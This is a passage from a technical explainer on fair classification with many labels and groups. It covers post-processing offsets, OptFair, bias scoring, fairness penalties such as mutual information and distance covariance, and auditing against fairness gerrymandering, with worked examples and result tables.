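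The boundaries are still straight in the triangle, but they can now rotate as well as shift. Equal recall for every label is a simpler case that uses only the entries where j equals k, so the corrected score is p_k(x)(1 + b_(a,k)). This multiplies each label's probability by a group-specific factor instead of adding an offset.

Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, puts all these criteria in one linear program and gets the corrections from the program's multipliers. An engineer first trains ordinary models to predict the label and, where necessary, group membership. Solving the program then requires only unlabelled examples. Like the game of Agarwal and colleagues, LinearPost can't impose predictive parity.

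### When the hospital does not know the group

If the group is unknown, the correction is an average of the groups' offsets, weighted by the patient's estimated chance of belonging to each. For demographic parity, the corrected score is

p_k(x) + Σ_a s_a(x) b_(a,k)

where s_a(x) is the probability that patient x is in group a. With the offsets from the earlier example, a patient who is 70% likely to be in group a gets corrections of −0.02 for "urgent" and +0.02 for "routine". Her scores are 0.43 and 0.42, so she stays "urgent". She would become "routine" only if the chance exceeded 75%. A group-blind rule therefore usually needs larger offsets to close the same gap, and it changes the labels of some people in the wrong group.

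For equalized odds, the weights are the probabilities that a person has each combination of group and true label. With five labels and five groups, the engineer has to estimate 25 probabilities for each person. Xian and Zhao suggest either training one model for all the combinations or multiplying the predictions of two simpler models.

### Ties

The offset rule doesn't specify what to do when two corrected scores tie. This matters when many people tie at once, as in the hospital where everyone in group a has a 60% chance of being urgent. The hospital needs to label 60% of the group "urgent", but with any offsets, everyone in the group gets the same corrected scores. If "urgent" loses less than 0.20 relative to "routine", everyone stays "urgent", and if it loses more, everyone becomes "routine". At exactly 0.20 the scores tie, and the hospital has to choose 60% of the patients at random.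 Without a lottery, it could achieve parity only by giving everyone in both groups the same label, which would cut accuracy from 76% to 60%. Decision trees often produce such ties, because everyone in the same leaf gets the same probabilities.

Denis and colleagues assume that differences between probabilities are continuously distributed, so ties almost never happen. When the assumption fails, they make it true by adding a small random number to each score. Xian and Zhao do the same, with noise about one ten-thousandth the size of the scores. By their bound, with five labels, noise of up to 0.0001 in either direction would lower accuracy by at most 0.025 percentage points.

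Noise that small normally affects only ties. But under equalized odds with known groups, the correction may cancel most of the difference between two scores, so that the noise determines which is higher. With two labels, this reproduces the coin flips that Hardt and colleagues use when a score is more accurate for one group than another.

Two patients with identical data can then receive different labels, which Xian and Zhao acknowledge could seem unfair. They suggest leaving out the noise and adjusting the tolerance until the result is acceptable. That may be difficult when a large share of a group has the same score.

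### How accurate the scores have to be

For group-aware demographic parity, inaccurate probabilities reduce accuracy but not fairness, because the engineer can count how often each group receives each label whether or not the labels are right. Xian and colleagues proved that the resulting error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most the average total error in the probabilities. If the three probabilities are off by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on average, the hospital's error rate is at most 4 percentage points above the best possible.

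Scores are calibrated within a group if, among people in that group with the same predicted probabilities, the true labels occur at those rates. When the scores are calibrated within every group, no other fair rule that uses only the scores and the group can be more accurate than the rule that shifts the scores, even if the scores are uninformative and far from the true probabilities. An engineer with labelled data can recalibrate the scores before calculating the offsets.

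When the rule relies on estimates of group membership, or of the true label, errors in those estimates can also make it unfair. Xian and Zhao show that the disparity can exceed the tolerance by up to

2 × (average error in the estimated membership) / (the group's share of the population)

For a group with 1% of the population, an average error of 0.001 allows an excess of 20 percentage points. The estimates only have to match each group's true share on average among people with similar predictions, so they don't have to be right for each person. Xian and Zhao recommend calibrating the group predictor on additional labelled data whenever the tolerance is tight.

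A tight tolerance also makes accuracy more sensitive to errors in the group predictor. The bound on the accuracy loss contains the factor ε/(α + ε), where α is the tolerance (the permitted disparity) and ε is the group predictor's error. If ε is 0.01, tightening the tolerance from 0.09 to 0.01 raises the factor from 0.1 to 0.5. This may help explain why accuracy often falls steeply as the tolerance approaches zero.

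### OptFair

Zhang and colleagues derived the optimal rule in 2026 without assuming that ties are rare. Their theorem requires only that some classifier satisfy the constraints exactly, and giving everyone the same label always does. The best fair rule then chooses among the labels with the highest corrected score, at random if necessary. But the theorem doesn't give the odds for that choice, so they add a term to the objective that rewards spreading each person's probability over several labels. The solution is

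h_k(x) = e^(β_k(x)/τ) / Σ_j e^(β_j(x)/τ)

where β_k(x) is the corrected score and τ, the temperature, sets the strength of the added term. As τ falls towards zero, the label with the highest score gets nearly all the probability.

The added term also makes the objective smooth, so simple gradient methods can find the multipliers quickly. Zhang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.05 and 0.02 and describe the resulting classifier as nearly deterministic, which is true for most people but not for close calls. With corrected scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the patient gets "urgent" 27% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 8% of the time at 0.02. The term lowers accuracy by at most τ log K, or about 8 percentage points for five labels at the higher temperature. Lower temperatures reduce this loss but make the bounds on estimation error worse.

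OptFair can also correct the model during training. It alternates between updating the model and raising the multipliers of violated constraints. Every training example carries a weight for every label:

weight on label k = (1 if k is the true label, 0 otherwise) + b_(a,k) + κ

The constant κ keeps the weights positive. If κ is 0.10 and group a has the offsets used above, a routine patient in group a has weights of 0.05 for "urgent", 1.15 for "routine" and 0.10 for "no care needed". Unlike GEG, this weighting preserves the penalty for every wrong label.

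### Results with more labels and groups

Zhang and colleagues compared OptFair with seven group-blind methods on Adult, the Brazilian exam data (ENEM), ACSIncome and CelebA. Four of these intervene during training. The other three are FairProjection, LinearPost and FRAPPÉ, which trains a small correction on top of a finished model. According to their plots, OptFair balanced accuracy and fairness best overall, with the clearest advantage during training.

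The comparison is limited because it excludes the group-aware offset methods of Denis and colleagues and of Xian and colleagues. It also omits calibration for all the post-processing methods, although Xian and Zhao recommend that step for LinearPost when the tolerance is tight.

The figures for OptFair itself show how closely it meets a strict limit, a demographic parity gap of 0.001 from the population rate. They are averages over three runs.

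| Data | Labels | Accuracy, during training | Disparity, during training | Accuracy, after training | Disparity, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 82.8% | 0.005 | 83.2% | 0.005 |
| ENEM | 5 | 29.6% | 0.019 | 27.5% | 0.006 |
| ACSIncome | 5 | 47.0% | 0.026 | 44.3% | 0.055 |
| CelebA | 4 | 71.5% | 0.016 | 73.8% | 0.017 |

Every disparity was above the limit, at about 5 times the limit on Adult and up to 55 times on ACSIncome, though most were still small in absolute terms. Correcting during training worked better on ACSIncome, while correcting afterwards was more accurate on CelebA at about the same disparity. Using both in sequence usually gave results between the two. Always choosing the most probable label instead of drawing one at random changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and raised the disparity by at most 0.011.

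On ENEM, much of the small accuracy advantage over guessing disappeared. Accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 33.6% for the original model in the FairProjection experiments and 20% for guessing among five labels. The setups differ, so the exact loss is uncertain, but a classifier this inaccurate isn't very useful.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of labels and groups across three tasks, which they built by combining CelebA attributes. The groups combined age, sex and black hair, and the labels combined smiling, a big nose, attractiveness and bags under the eyes. Some of these groups and labels are artificial, but few fairness datasets have so many of either. The criterion was equalized odds with a tolerance of 0.05.

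| | 2 groups, 4 labels | 4 groups, 8 labels | 8 groups, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Independent equations | 12 | 168 | 1,680 |
| Accuracy, uncorrected | 75.8% | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy, corrected during training | 75.2% | 58.5% | 48.9% |
| Accuracy, corrected after training | 75.2% | 60.9% | 46.4% |
| Disparity, uncorrected | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Disparity, corrected during training | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
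| Disparity, corrected after training | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

With two groups and four labels, OptFair nearly met the disparity limit and lost about half a percentage point of accuracy. With eight groups and 16 labels, it removed more than half of the original disparity, but the remainder was still at least five times the limit, and accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. The offset form of the rule makes the search manageable, but it doesn't make up for scarce training data. CelebA has about 200,000 images, and 60% were for training, so each of the 128 combinations of group and label had about 940 training images on average. Because the attributes are unevenly distributed, some combinations must have had far fewer, and sampling noise in those probably explains part of the remaining disparity.

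### Searching for the weights instead

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, described the optimal group-blind rule differently, for two labels. They start with the ordinary decision and ask which ones to reverse. Reversing a loan decision that has a 55% chance of being right costs 0.10 in expected accuracy, since the opposite decision has a 45% chance. Each applicant gets a bias score:

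bias score = (reduction in the gap from reversing the decision) / (loss of accuracy from reversing it)

For demographic parity between two groups, the bank reverses every decision whose score passes a threshold. Equalized odds has two gaps and therefore two scores, and the bank reverses a decision if a weighted sum of the scores exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues found that some decisions reversed at a limit of 0.15 were no longer reversed at the tighter limit of 0.01, so no single number can rank individual decisions by how unfair they are under equalized odds.

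The method finds the weights for two scores by drawing a line through every pair of points in a sample and testing each line on validation data. On CelebA, the sample had 5,000 points, which gives about 12.5 million lines. With three scores, the search would cover every set of three points, and with four scores, every set of four, so it grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Equalized odds with two labels and four groups has six independent gaps, so the search would cover about 2 × 10^19 sets of six points.

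The search, not the rule, causes this explosion. In their proof, Chen and colleagues also obtain the weights from a convex problem, much like those solved by Xian and Zhao and by Zhang and colleagues. The search adds a direct check of accuracy and fairness on labelled validation data, so Chen and colleagues' bound on the excess disparity doesn't depend on how accurate the predicted probabilities are.

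The method works well with few constraints. Averaged over six CelebA tasks, a limit of 0.01 reduced the equalized odds gap from 24.5 to 2.3 percentage points and accuracy from 83.9% to 81.6%. The method of Hardt and colleagues reached a similar gap, but its accuracy was 77.2%, even though it used each person's group. On COMPAS, the gaps on new data were well above the limits, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small validation set of 1,056 people. Accuracy also fell sharply, which they attribute to having too few training examples to estimate the probabilities.

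### Objections to treating groups differently

Group-aware offsets, like separate thresholds, can give different labels to two patients with the same probabilities, so they raise the same legal question as Putzel and Lee's tables. Chen and colleagues add that privacy rules often make a person's group unavailable when the decision is made.

One defence of the offsets is that they affect only close calls, where the hospital was already unsure. Chen and colleagues note a similar pattern in university admissions, where closing a gender gap typically disadvantages borderline applicants. Affecting only close calls limits the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't address the objection that groups should not be treated differently at all.

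Group-blind rules don't require a person's group as an input, but they still estimate it. This is a problem for people who don't resemble the rest of their group. Suppose a patient in group b has features that make her seem 90% likely to be in group a. In the worked example, her scores would be 0.41 for "urgent" and 0.44 for "routine", so she would lose the "urgent" label. The group-aware rule would move her scores the other way. A hospital that wants equal rates may reasonably prefer to ask patients for their group.

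### Methods that still need a single threshold

Many new methods still cover only two labels. For example, in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (June 2026), Sakata and Fukuchi train a model so that a later correction loses less accuracy. The training moves scores towards the thresholds that would give exact demographic parity. Relaxing the parity limit changes decisions for people near those thresholds, so having more people there lets the bank recover more accuracy. The bank can then change the limit without retraining. On CelebA and Adult, the method gave a better overall trade-off than ordinary group thresholds and three methods that intervene during training.

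Sakata and Fukuchi say that extending their method to more labels and to combinations of attributes would take substantial work, because the optimal rules there "no longer admit simple thresholding structures". Their method uses one number to set both groups' thresholds. The gap between the groups changes in one direction as that number rises, so a binary search finds the right value, and a formula gives how that value changes as the model is trained. With five labels and eight groups there are 28 free offsets, and changing any of them can affect the rates of several labels. An engineer can still find the offsets by convex optimization, but the training procedure would need a new way to calculate how all 28 change when the model does.

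## Replacing the list of constraints with one penalty

Instead of constraining each rate separately, an engineer can add a single penalty, or regularizer, to the training loss and minimize

prediction loss + λ × disparity

The disparity is one number calculated over all the labels and groups, and λ sets the trade-off between reducing it and keeping accuracy. If the disparity changes smoothly with the model's parameters, ordinary training software can minimize the sum of the loss and the penalty, without finding a multiplier for each constraint. The same line of code works for two labels or 28. The hard part is choosing how to turn a large table of rates into one number.

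### Adding up the gaps in loss

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, use a simple sum. They calculate the model's average loss in each cell, L(k, a), compare it with the average loss L(k) for everyone with the same true label, and add up the differences:

Σ_k Σ_a |L(k, a) − L(k)|

The penalty is one term in the objective, but it has KG parts, or 56 for BiasBios. The method uses log loss, so a cell's average loss is roughly −log of its recall. Reducing the gaps in loss therefore tends to equalize recall for every label.

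Average log loss only roughly tracks recall. Suppose a model assigns "urgent" a probability of 60% for every urgent patient in group a. In group b, it assigns 90% for half of the urgent patients and 40% for the other half, whose remaining 60% goes to "routine". The average losses are equal because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. But if the hospital uses the most likely label, recall for "urgent" is 100% in group a and 50% in group b.

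With two groups, the penalty changes the weights of the cells. In ordinary training, a cell's average loss is weighted by its share of the data. The penalty adds λ to that weight for the group with the higher loss and subtracts λ for the other group. If λ is 0.01 and the cell with the lower loss has 0.7% of the data, its weight becomes negative, and training pushes the model toward worse predictions on that cell. Cells this small are common in BiasBios, where the 20 rarest occupations share about 27% of the training data, or roughly 0.7% per cell.

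Shen and colleagues tested the method on these biographies and tried each half of the reweighting separately. The recall gap below is the root mean square of the gender gaps in recall for the 28 occupations, in percentage points. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it weights every occupation equally.

| Training method | Accuracy | Average F1 | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.2% | 76.0% | 16.7 |
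| Loss-gap penalty | 81.5% | 72.1% | 12.8 |
| Only raising the worse-off cells' weights | 80.0% | 72.1% | 9.0 |
| Only lowering the better-off cells' weights | 76.7% | 53.2% | 19.2 |
| Penalty on gaps from the overall loss | 81.7% | 75.1% | 12.7 |
| FairBatch | 81.8% | 75.1% | 10.8 |

Lowering weights caused the damage, as expected if some of them became negative. Comparing every cell's loss with the overall loss, instead of the average loss for its label, protected the rare occupations better. FairBatch, which changes how often training draws examples from each cell, did better than the full penalty on all three measures. A method with explicit constraints didn't converge on this dataset, which favours penalties. All the experiments used two groups.

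### Mutual information

A more principled choice is mutual information, which measures how much a person's group reveals about the label she receives:

I = Σ_a Σ_k P(a, k) log [P(a, k) / (P(a) P(k))]

Here P(a, k) is the share of all people who are in group a and receive label k. Mutual information is zero exactly when the label and the group are independent, which is demographic parity for any number of labels and groups. It is also an average over groups:

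I = Σ_a π_a KL(r_a ‖ q)

where π_a is the group's share of the population, r_a its distribution of labels and q the distribution for everyone.

Suppose a hospital labels 4,000 patients as follows:

| | Urgent | Routine | No care needed | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Group b | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2,000 |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% | 30% | 4,000 |

With natural logarithms, the divergences are

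group a: 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) = 0.0305

group b: 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) = 0.0288

Each group is half of the patients, so the mutual information is about 0.030.

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity both to measure unfairness and to penalize it. It covers other criteria by changing what must be independent of the group. For equal accuracy, this is whether the prediction is correct. For equalized odds, it calculates mutual information separately among people with each true label, then takes a weighted sum. Training uses the model's predicted probabilities instead of final labels, so, as with FairProjection, groups can have equal average probabilities but different rates of final labels.

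The experiment on the Adult dataset used eight groups, defined by sex, race and whether the person lived in a family. With enough weight on the penalty, the rates of high-income predictions for any two groups differed by at most 20 percentage points, which is a generous limit. Equal opportunity was harder to achieve because only a quarter of the people have high incomes. Training for equal accuracy considerably widened the gaps in true positive rates.

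The test with more than two labels used CelebA. The labels were blond, brown and black hair, and the four groups were defined by sex and whether the person was chubby. The strongest penalty reduced mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%. That is a good result on average, but chubby women were hundreds of times rarer than other women, so they had very little influence on the 96% figure.

Monnier and colleagues also compared MIFair with an earlier penalty that adds up each group's deviation from the overall rate, again using Adult, with 20 groups defined by sex and race. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.6% and the deviations added up to 1.10. At 90% of the maximum strength, MIFair had 78.8% accuracy and a total of 0.19. The earlier penalty reduced the total to 0.08, but its accuracy was 60.2%, well below the roughly 75% achieved by predicting a low income for everybody. MIFair was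 more useful here, although it too lost more than half of the unpenalized model's accuracy advantage over that trivial rule.

### How an average hides a rare group

Now suppose the hospital's 4,000 patients include a group of only 100, and it sends all of them home:

| | Urgent | Routine | No care needed | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 40% | 30% | 30% | 3,900 |
| Rare group | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
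| Everyone | 39% | 29.25% | 31.75% | 4,000 |

The rare group's divergence is log(1/0.3175) = 1.147, about 40 times as large as either divergence in the first table. But the group is only 2.5% of patients, so it adds 0.029 to the average, and the majority adds 0.0007. Mutual information is therefore 0.029, practically the same as before, even though the largest gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

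This happened in the Adult experiment. Before Monnier and colleagues added any penalty, mutual information was only 0.0037, yet at least two of the eight groups differed by more than 20 points. The smallest groups were about 2% of the data.

A low value does limit the disparity for every group, but the limit is weak for small ones. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the share of group a that would need different labels to match the overall distribution is at most

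√(I / (2π_a))

For a mutual information of 0.03, this bound is 17% for a group with half the population and 77% for a group with 2.5% of it. To guarantee at most 5% for the smaller group, the engineer would have to reduce mutual information to 0.000125, less than 1/200 of its value in either table.

She could instead give every group equal weight in the average. The rare group would then dominate the penalty, but the noise in its rates would too.

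### Noise from small batches

Large models train on small batches of data, and each batch gives a new estimate of the penalty. The average prediction loss in a random batch is right on average. Mutual information comes out too high, like the summaries of disparity that Lum and colleagues studied. If a classifier treats all groups alike, the mutual information between group and final label in a batch of n people averages about

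(K − 1)(G − 1) / (2n)

The numerator is the number of independent equations for demographic parity, so the error in the estimate grows with the length of the list. In a batch of 256, the false disparity is about 0.004 for three labels and two groups, and about 0.055 for five labels and eight groups. The second figure is nearly twice the value for the hospital that sent a whole group home. Using predicted probabilities makes the error smaller, but training can then reduce the error further by making everyone's probabilities more alike, which lowers accuracy and helps no group.

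Monnier and colleagues avoided most of this on Adult by using all 33,916 training examples as a single batch. That is practical for a network with 16 hidden units but not for a large model.

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, solve the problem with a close relative of mutual information:

D = Σ_a π_a Σ_k (r_a(k) − q_k)² / q_k

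D is also zero only under demographic parity, and it is never smaller than mutual information, so reducing it limits mutual information too. Small batches give misleading estimates of D because the overall rate q_k is in the denominator, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Lowy and colleagues rewrite D as an average in which each term depends on one person, maximized over a table of auxiliary numbers. One person chosen at random then gives an unbiased estimate of that average. Training alternates between adjusting the model to lower the objective and adjusting the table to raise it.

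They prove that this converges to an approximate solution with any batch size, even one, and report that its advantage over other methods is largest with small batches and many groups. During training, the software adjusts a table of GK numbers, one for each combination of label and group, much as in the game of Agarwal and colleagues, but the engineer doesn't have to manage them. An exact optimizer doesn't help the rare group either, because D is 0.058 for the first hospital and 0.055 for the second.

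Using more data per batch doesn't remove the noise in the dataset itself. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a penalty called SAFER, which compares each subgroup with everybody else and penalizes mainly the part of the gap that sampling noise can't explain:

|gap| − 1.96 × standard error

The penalty treats the standard error as fixed at each training step, because otherwise the model could lower the penalty by making the estimate less certain. An extra term still adds a small penalty for gaps near the threshold.

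The benefit was clearest on German Credit, a loan dataset with 500 training examples, 32 subgroups and almost no gaps that a statistical test could confirm. Even with a strong penalty, SAFER kept the log loss at about 0.53, the same as without a penalty. Removing the threshold raised the log loss to 0.69, the same as predicting a 50% chance for everyone. On Adult, with 228 subgroups, SAFER halved the confirmed disparity with a log loss of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for an ordinary penalty on squared gaps. The comparison favours SAFER somewhat, because its training objective closely follows the measure of disparity. All the tasks had two labels. Because SAFER ignores gaps that could be noise, it may also leave a real gap in a small group uncorrected.

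### Distance covariance and attributes of different types

Mutual information in this form requires distinct groups, so an engineer who wants to include age has to divide it into bands. Distance covariance works directly with numbers, categories or a mixture. It compares people in pairs and asks whether those with more different attributes also tend to get more different predictions. Pick three people at random. Let p_12 be the distance between the first two people's predictions, s_12 the distance between their protected attributes, and s_13 the same for the first and third. The squared distance covariance is

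E[p_12 s_12] + E[p_12] E[s_12] − 2E[p_12 s_13]

Distance covariance is zero only when predictions and attributes are independent, whereas ordinary covariance with the distance to the decision boundary can be zero even when the groups' rates differ.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to use distance covariance with several attributes. One is to calculate it separately for each attribute and add up the results, but this misses combinations. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men as patients, and labels all the Black women and white men "urgent" and nobody else. Half of each sex and half of each race receive the label, so both distance covariances are zero.

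Joint distance covariance adds terms for combinations of attributes, but some of those terms also depend on how the attributes relate to each other. If age and ethnicity are related in the data, no model can reduce the penalty to zero, and a large λ can make training unstable. Lee and colleagues therefore propose concatenated distance covariance, which puts all of a person's attributes into one vector and measures the dependence between that vector and the prediction. This penalty can reach zero. Calculating it uses every pair of people, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 people, but still takes much less computation than an earlier method that scales with the cube of the sample size.

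They tested both versions on COMPAS, with sex, four ethnic categories and exact age as the attributes:

| | Accuracy | Variation in predictions that lies between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66.3% | 25% |
| Joint version | 64.6% | 10% |
| Concatenated version | 63.2% | 9% |

Some disparities persisted among the youngest and oldest people. Only 71 people in the training set were over 65, and five of them were men in the "Other" ethnic category. In a second test, on 100,000 motor insurance policies, the concatenated version cut the variation between subgroups from 8% to 0.6% and raised a standard measure of prediction error by less than 1%. That model predicts the number of claims, so neither test shows how the method handles many unordered labels.

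Distance covariance is even less sensitive to rare groups than mutual information. With two groups and a distance of 1 between any two different labels, the formula simplifies to

2π²(1 − π)² × Σ_k (r_a(k) − r_b(k))²

where π is one group's share. A small group therefore counts roughly in proportion to the square of its size. The first hospital scores 0.010 and the second 0.0009, so by this measure, the hospital that sends an entire group home is eleven times fairer.

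### Coherent risk measures

Coherent risk measures come from finance, where they summarize the possible losses of an investment. They satisfy a few axioms, one of which is that the measured risk can't fall when every loss rises. Dentcheva and Tian apply them to classification errors. They start with the losses within each cell, combine the groups within each true label, and then combine the labels. At each level, the objective is

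average loss + κ × average excess over that average

where κ is between 0 and 1 and losses below the average count as zero excess. For two groups, the second part equals κπ_aπ_b times the difference between their losses. If two equal groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.5 and κ is 1, the total is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. There is no permitted gap. Training accepts a difference whenever removing it would raise the total.

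This method also reweights the groups, but more gently than that of Shen and colleagues. The worse-off group's weight rises by a factor of 1 + κ(1 − π_b), where π_b is its share, and the other group's weight falls but never below zero. Making predictions worse for the better-off group therefore never lowers the total. The limit on κ also restricts how much the method can help a rare group, whose weight less than doubles at this level. If 99% of people have a loss of 0.3 and the remaining 1% have a loss of 2.0, the total is only about 0.33, lower than in the example with equal groups.

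The framework can also use Average Value-at-Risk, which averages the losses of the worst-off share α of the population. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share, the average covers only the worst-off group. That comes close to a guarantee for the worst group, but it makes training depend heavily on the cells with the least data. Dentcheva and Tian used the average excess in their experiments.

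Those experiments had only two labels, although the method allows more. The fairness measure on Adult was the lowest group's true positive rate divided by the highest group's. With race in three categories, the method raised this ratio to 0.88, from 0.74 for an ordinary linear classifier, and slightly improved F1. Randomly changing 20% of the recorded races in the training data barely reduced the benefit. With sex as the attribute, the method was about as fair as the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues.

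They then trained models on Californian census data to predict who has public health insurance, and tested them in eight states:

| Groups | Ordinary classifier | Covariance constraint | Reductions method | Coherent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Race (5) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Sex and race (10) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The advantage grew with the number of groups, while with five and ten groups the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues did worse than no correction. F1 hardly changed on average, but it fell noticeably in Florida, Georgia and Texas.

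It is less clear that the penalty on differences between groups caused the improvement. When Dentcheva and Tian varied κ at that level, the results on the insurance data hardly changed. Raising κ at the level that balances the two labels did help. That could push the classifier to predict coverage more often, which would raise every group's true positive rate and bring the ratio closer to 1. The comparisons between groups cover only true positive rates, so they wouldn't show a matching rise in false positives. There was also little disparity to remove. With ten groups, a test of equal true positive rates rejected the ordinary classifier in 8.0% of cases, and it would reject a perfectly fair one in about 5%. On Adult, where the original disparity was much larger, the penalty on group differences did help.

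### One weight instead of many tolerances

A hospital might accept a gap of 5 percentage points for "routine" but only 1 point for "urgent". It can set those two tolerances directly in a list of constraints, whereas a single penalty can let a large improvement on "routine" make up for a remaining gap on "urgent". The engineer could give each part of the penalty its own weight, but then she again has a list of values to set. Even the equalized odds version of MIFair needs one weight per true label, which means 28 weights for BiasBios.

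No formula converts the penalty weight λ into a permitted gap, so the practitioner has to find a suitable value by trial and error. On Adult, Monnier and colleagues needed a weight of about 0.16 to bring every pair of groups within 20 points for demographic parity, and about 13 for equal opportunity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting near the ratio of the ordinary loss to the unweighted penalty. They tried 17 values on COMPAS, with ten training runs each, and describe their choice as arbitrary because the application had no set fairness requirement.

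Mutual information also penalizes small gaps very little. Near parity, the penalty is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so reducing the first hospital's gap from 20 points to 2 would cut the penalty by 99%. Closing the last 2 points would remove only the remaining 1%, so training will leave them if they improve accuracy even slightly. A larger λ shrinks the remaining gap, but it penalizes gaps more heavily for every label and group at once. If one rare group is still outside the hospital's limit, the engineer may have to accept worse predictions for everyone else to bring it within the limit. She will know that the group is outside the limit only if she checks the rates one by one.

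## Many attributes and overlapping groups

The number of groups, G, grows quickly when a hospital wants to protect several attributes at once. Suppose it records M attributes with two values each. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, count the groups in several ways:

- Taking one attribute at a time gives 2M groups, such as women, men, older patients and younger patients. These groups overlap.
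- Taking every full combination gives 2^M groups, and each patient belongs to exactly one.
- Fixing some attributes and leaving the others open gives 3^M − 1 groups. Each attribute has its first value, has its second value or is left open, and the 1 removes the "group" that contains everybody.

| Two-valued attributes | One at a time | Full combinations | Some attributes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
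| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 242 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,048 |

With 10,000 patients and ten binary attributes, each combination of all ten attributes has fewer than ten patients on average. If the patients are also divided by five labels, the average falls to about two for each combination and label.

The 59,048 groups don't require more equations than the 1,024 full combinations. Each larger group consists of full combinations, so its rate is an average of theirs. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo prove that fairness for every full combination implies fairness for all the overlapping groups. But exact demographic parity with five labels takes 4,092 independent equations for the full combinations, compared with 40 if the hospital checks each attribute separately.

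### Fair for each attribute, unfair for combinations

Satisfying the 40 equations doesn't guarantee the other 4,052. A classifier can treat both sexes and both races equally on average and still treat combinations of sex and race in opposite ways, like the hospital that labelled only Black women and white men "urgent". Kearns, Neel and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, the classifier approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else.

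Checking pairs of attributes as well as single ones can still miss a disparity. Suppose ten attributes are each coded as 0 or 1, all combinations are equally common, and a classifier approves everyone whose codes add up to an odd number. It approves exactly half of every group defined by fixing the values of nine or fewer attributes. When all ten are fixed, it approves everyone in half of the groups and no one in the other half.

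An auditor can't demand fairness for every possible set of people either, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by a fairly simple rule on the protected attributes. The rule might require particular values for some attributes, or it might include everyone for whom a weighted sum of the attributes exceeds a cutoff. The second kind of rule can use numerical attributes such as age without dividing them into bands.

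### A game between a learner and an auditor

They also weight each group's disparity by its size. For a bank that wants equal false positive rates, meaning equal approval rates among people who would default, the condition is

α_g × |FPR_g − FPR| ≤ γ, for every group g

Here FPR_g is the group's false positive rate, FPR is the overall rate, and α_g is the share of all applicants who are in the group and would default. If γ is 0.005, the false positive rate of a group with an α_g of 10% can differ from the overall rate by up to 5 percentage points, and that of a group with an α_g of 1% by up to 50. A group with an α_g below 0.5% has no protection, because its allowed gap is more than 100 points, which is larger than any possible gap.

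The game of Agarwal and colleagues updates a multiplier for every constraint in every round, which is impractical with trillions of groups. Kearns and colleagues replace the price-setter with an auditor that looks for one group at a time:

1. The learner trains a classifier that minimizes its mistakes plus the penalties for the groups found so far.
2. The auditor takes an equal mixture of all the classifiers trained so far and searches for the group with the largest size-weighted gap.
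3. If that gap exceeds γ, the auditor puts a penalty of C on it. Otherwise it adds no penalty in that round.
4. The learner averages the penalties from all the rounds and trains again.

The result is the mixture, so the bank again has to pick a classifier at random for each applicant.

The auditor's search is a classification problem. Suppose the mixture approves 20% of all defaulters. The auditor gives each approved defaulter 0.8 points and each refused one −0.2. A group's total divided by the number of people in the data is its size-weighted gap. Among 1,000 applicants, a group with 50 defaulters, 20 of them approved, has a total of 20 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.2 = 10, which gives 0.01. The group's defaulters make up 5% of applicants and their approval rate is 20 points above the overall rate for defaulters, and 5% times 20 points is also 0.01. The auditor trains a model to identify people with high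 points using only their protected attributes, and the people it selects are the suspected group. The auditor also searches with the signs reversed to find a group whose approval rate is too low.

Suppose the average penalty on a group whose rate is too high is 2, and the group contains 10% of all defaulters. For the learner, approving a defaulter in the group then counts as 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 ordinary mistakes, and approving any other defaulter counts as 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

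The search requires only the protected attributes, the true labels and the decisions, so an outside auditor could run it without seeing the bank's other customer data.

The published method covers two labels, but the search extends to more. For equalized odds with K labels, the auditor could search separately for each pair of true and predicted labels. This requires K² searches in each direction, and each search can use only the people with one true label.

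### What makes auditing hard

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance even when no permitted rule predicts perfectly. If a rule based on protected attributes can partly predict who gets approved, the people it selects or the people it leaves out have an unusual approval rate. Conversely, if a group has an unusual approval rate, membership in that group partly predicts who gets approved.

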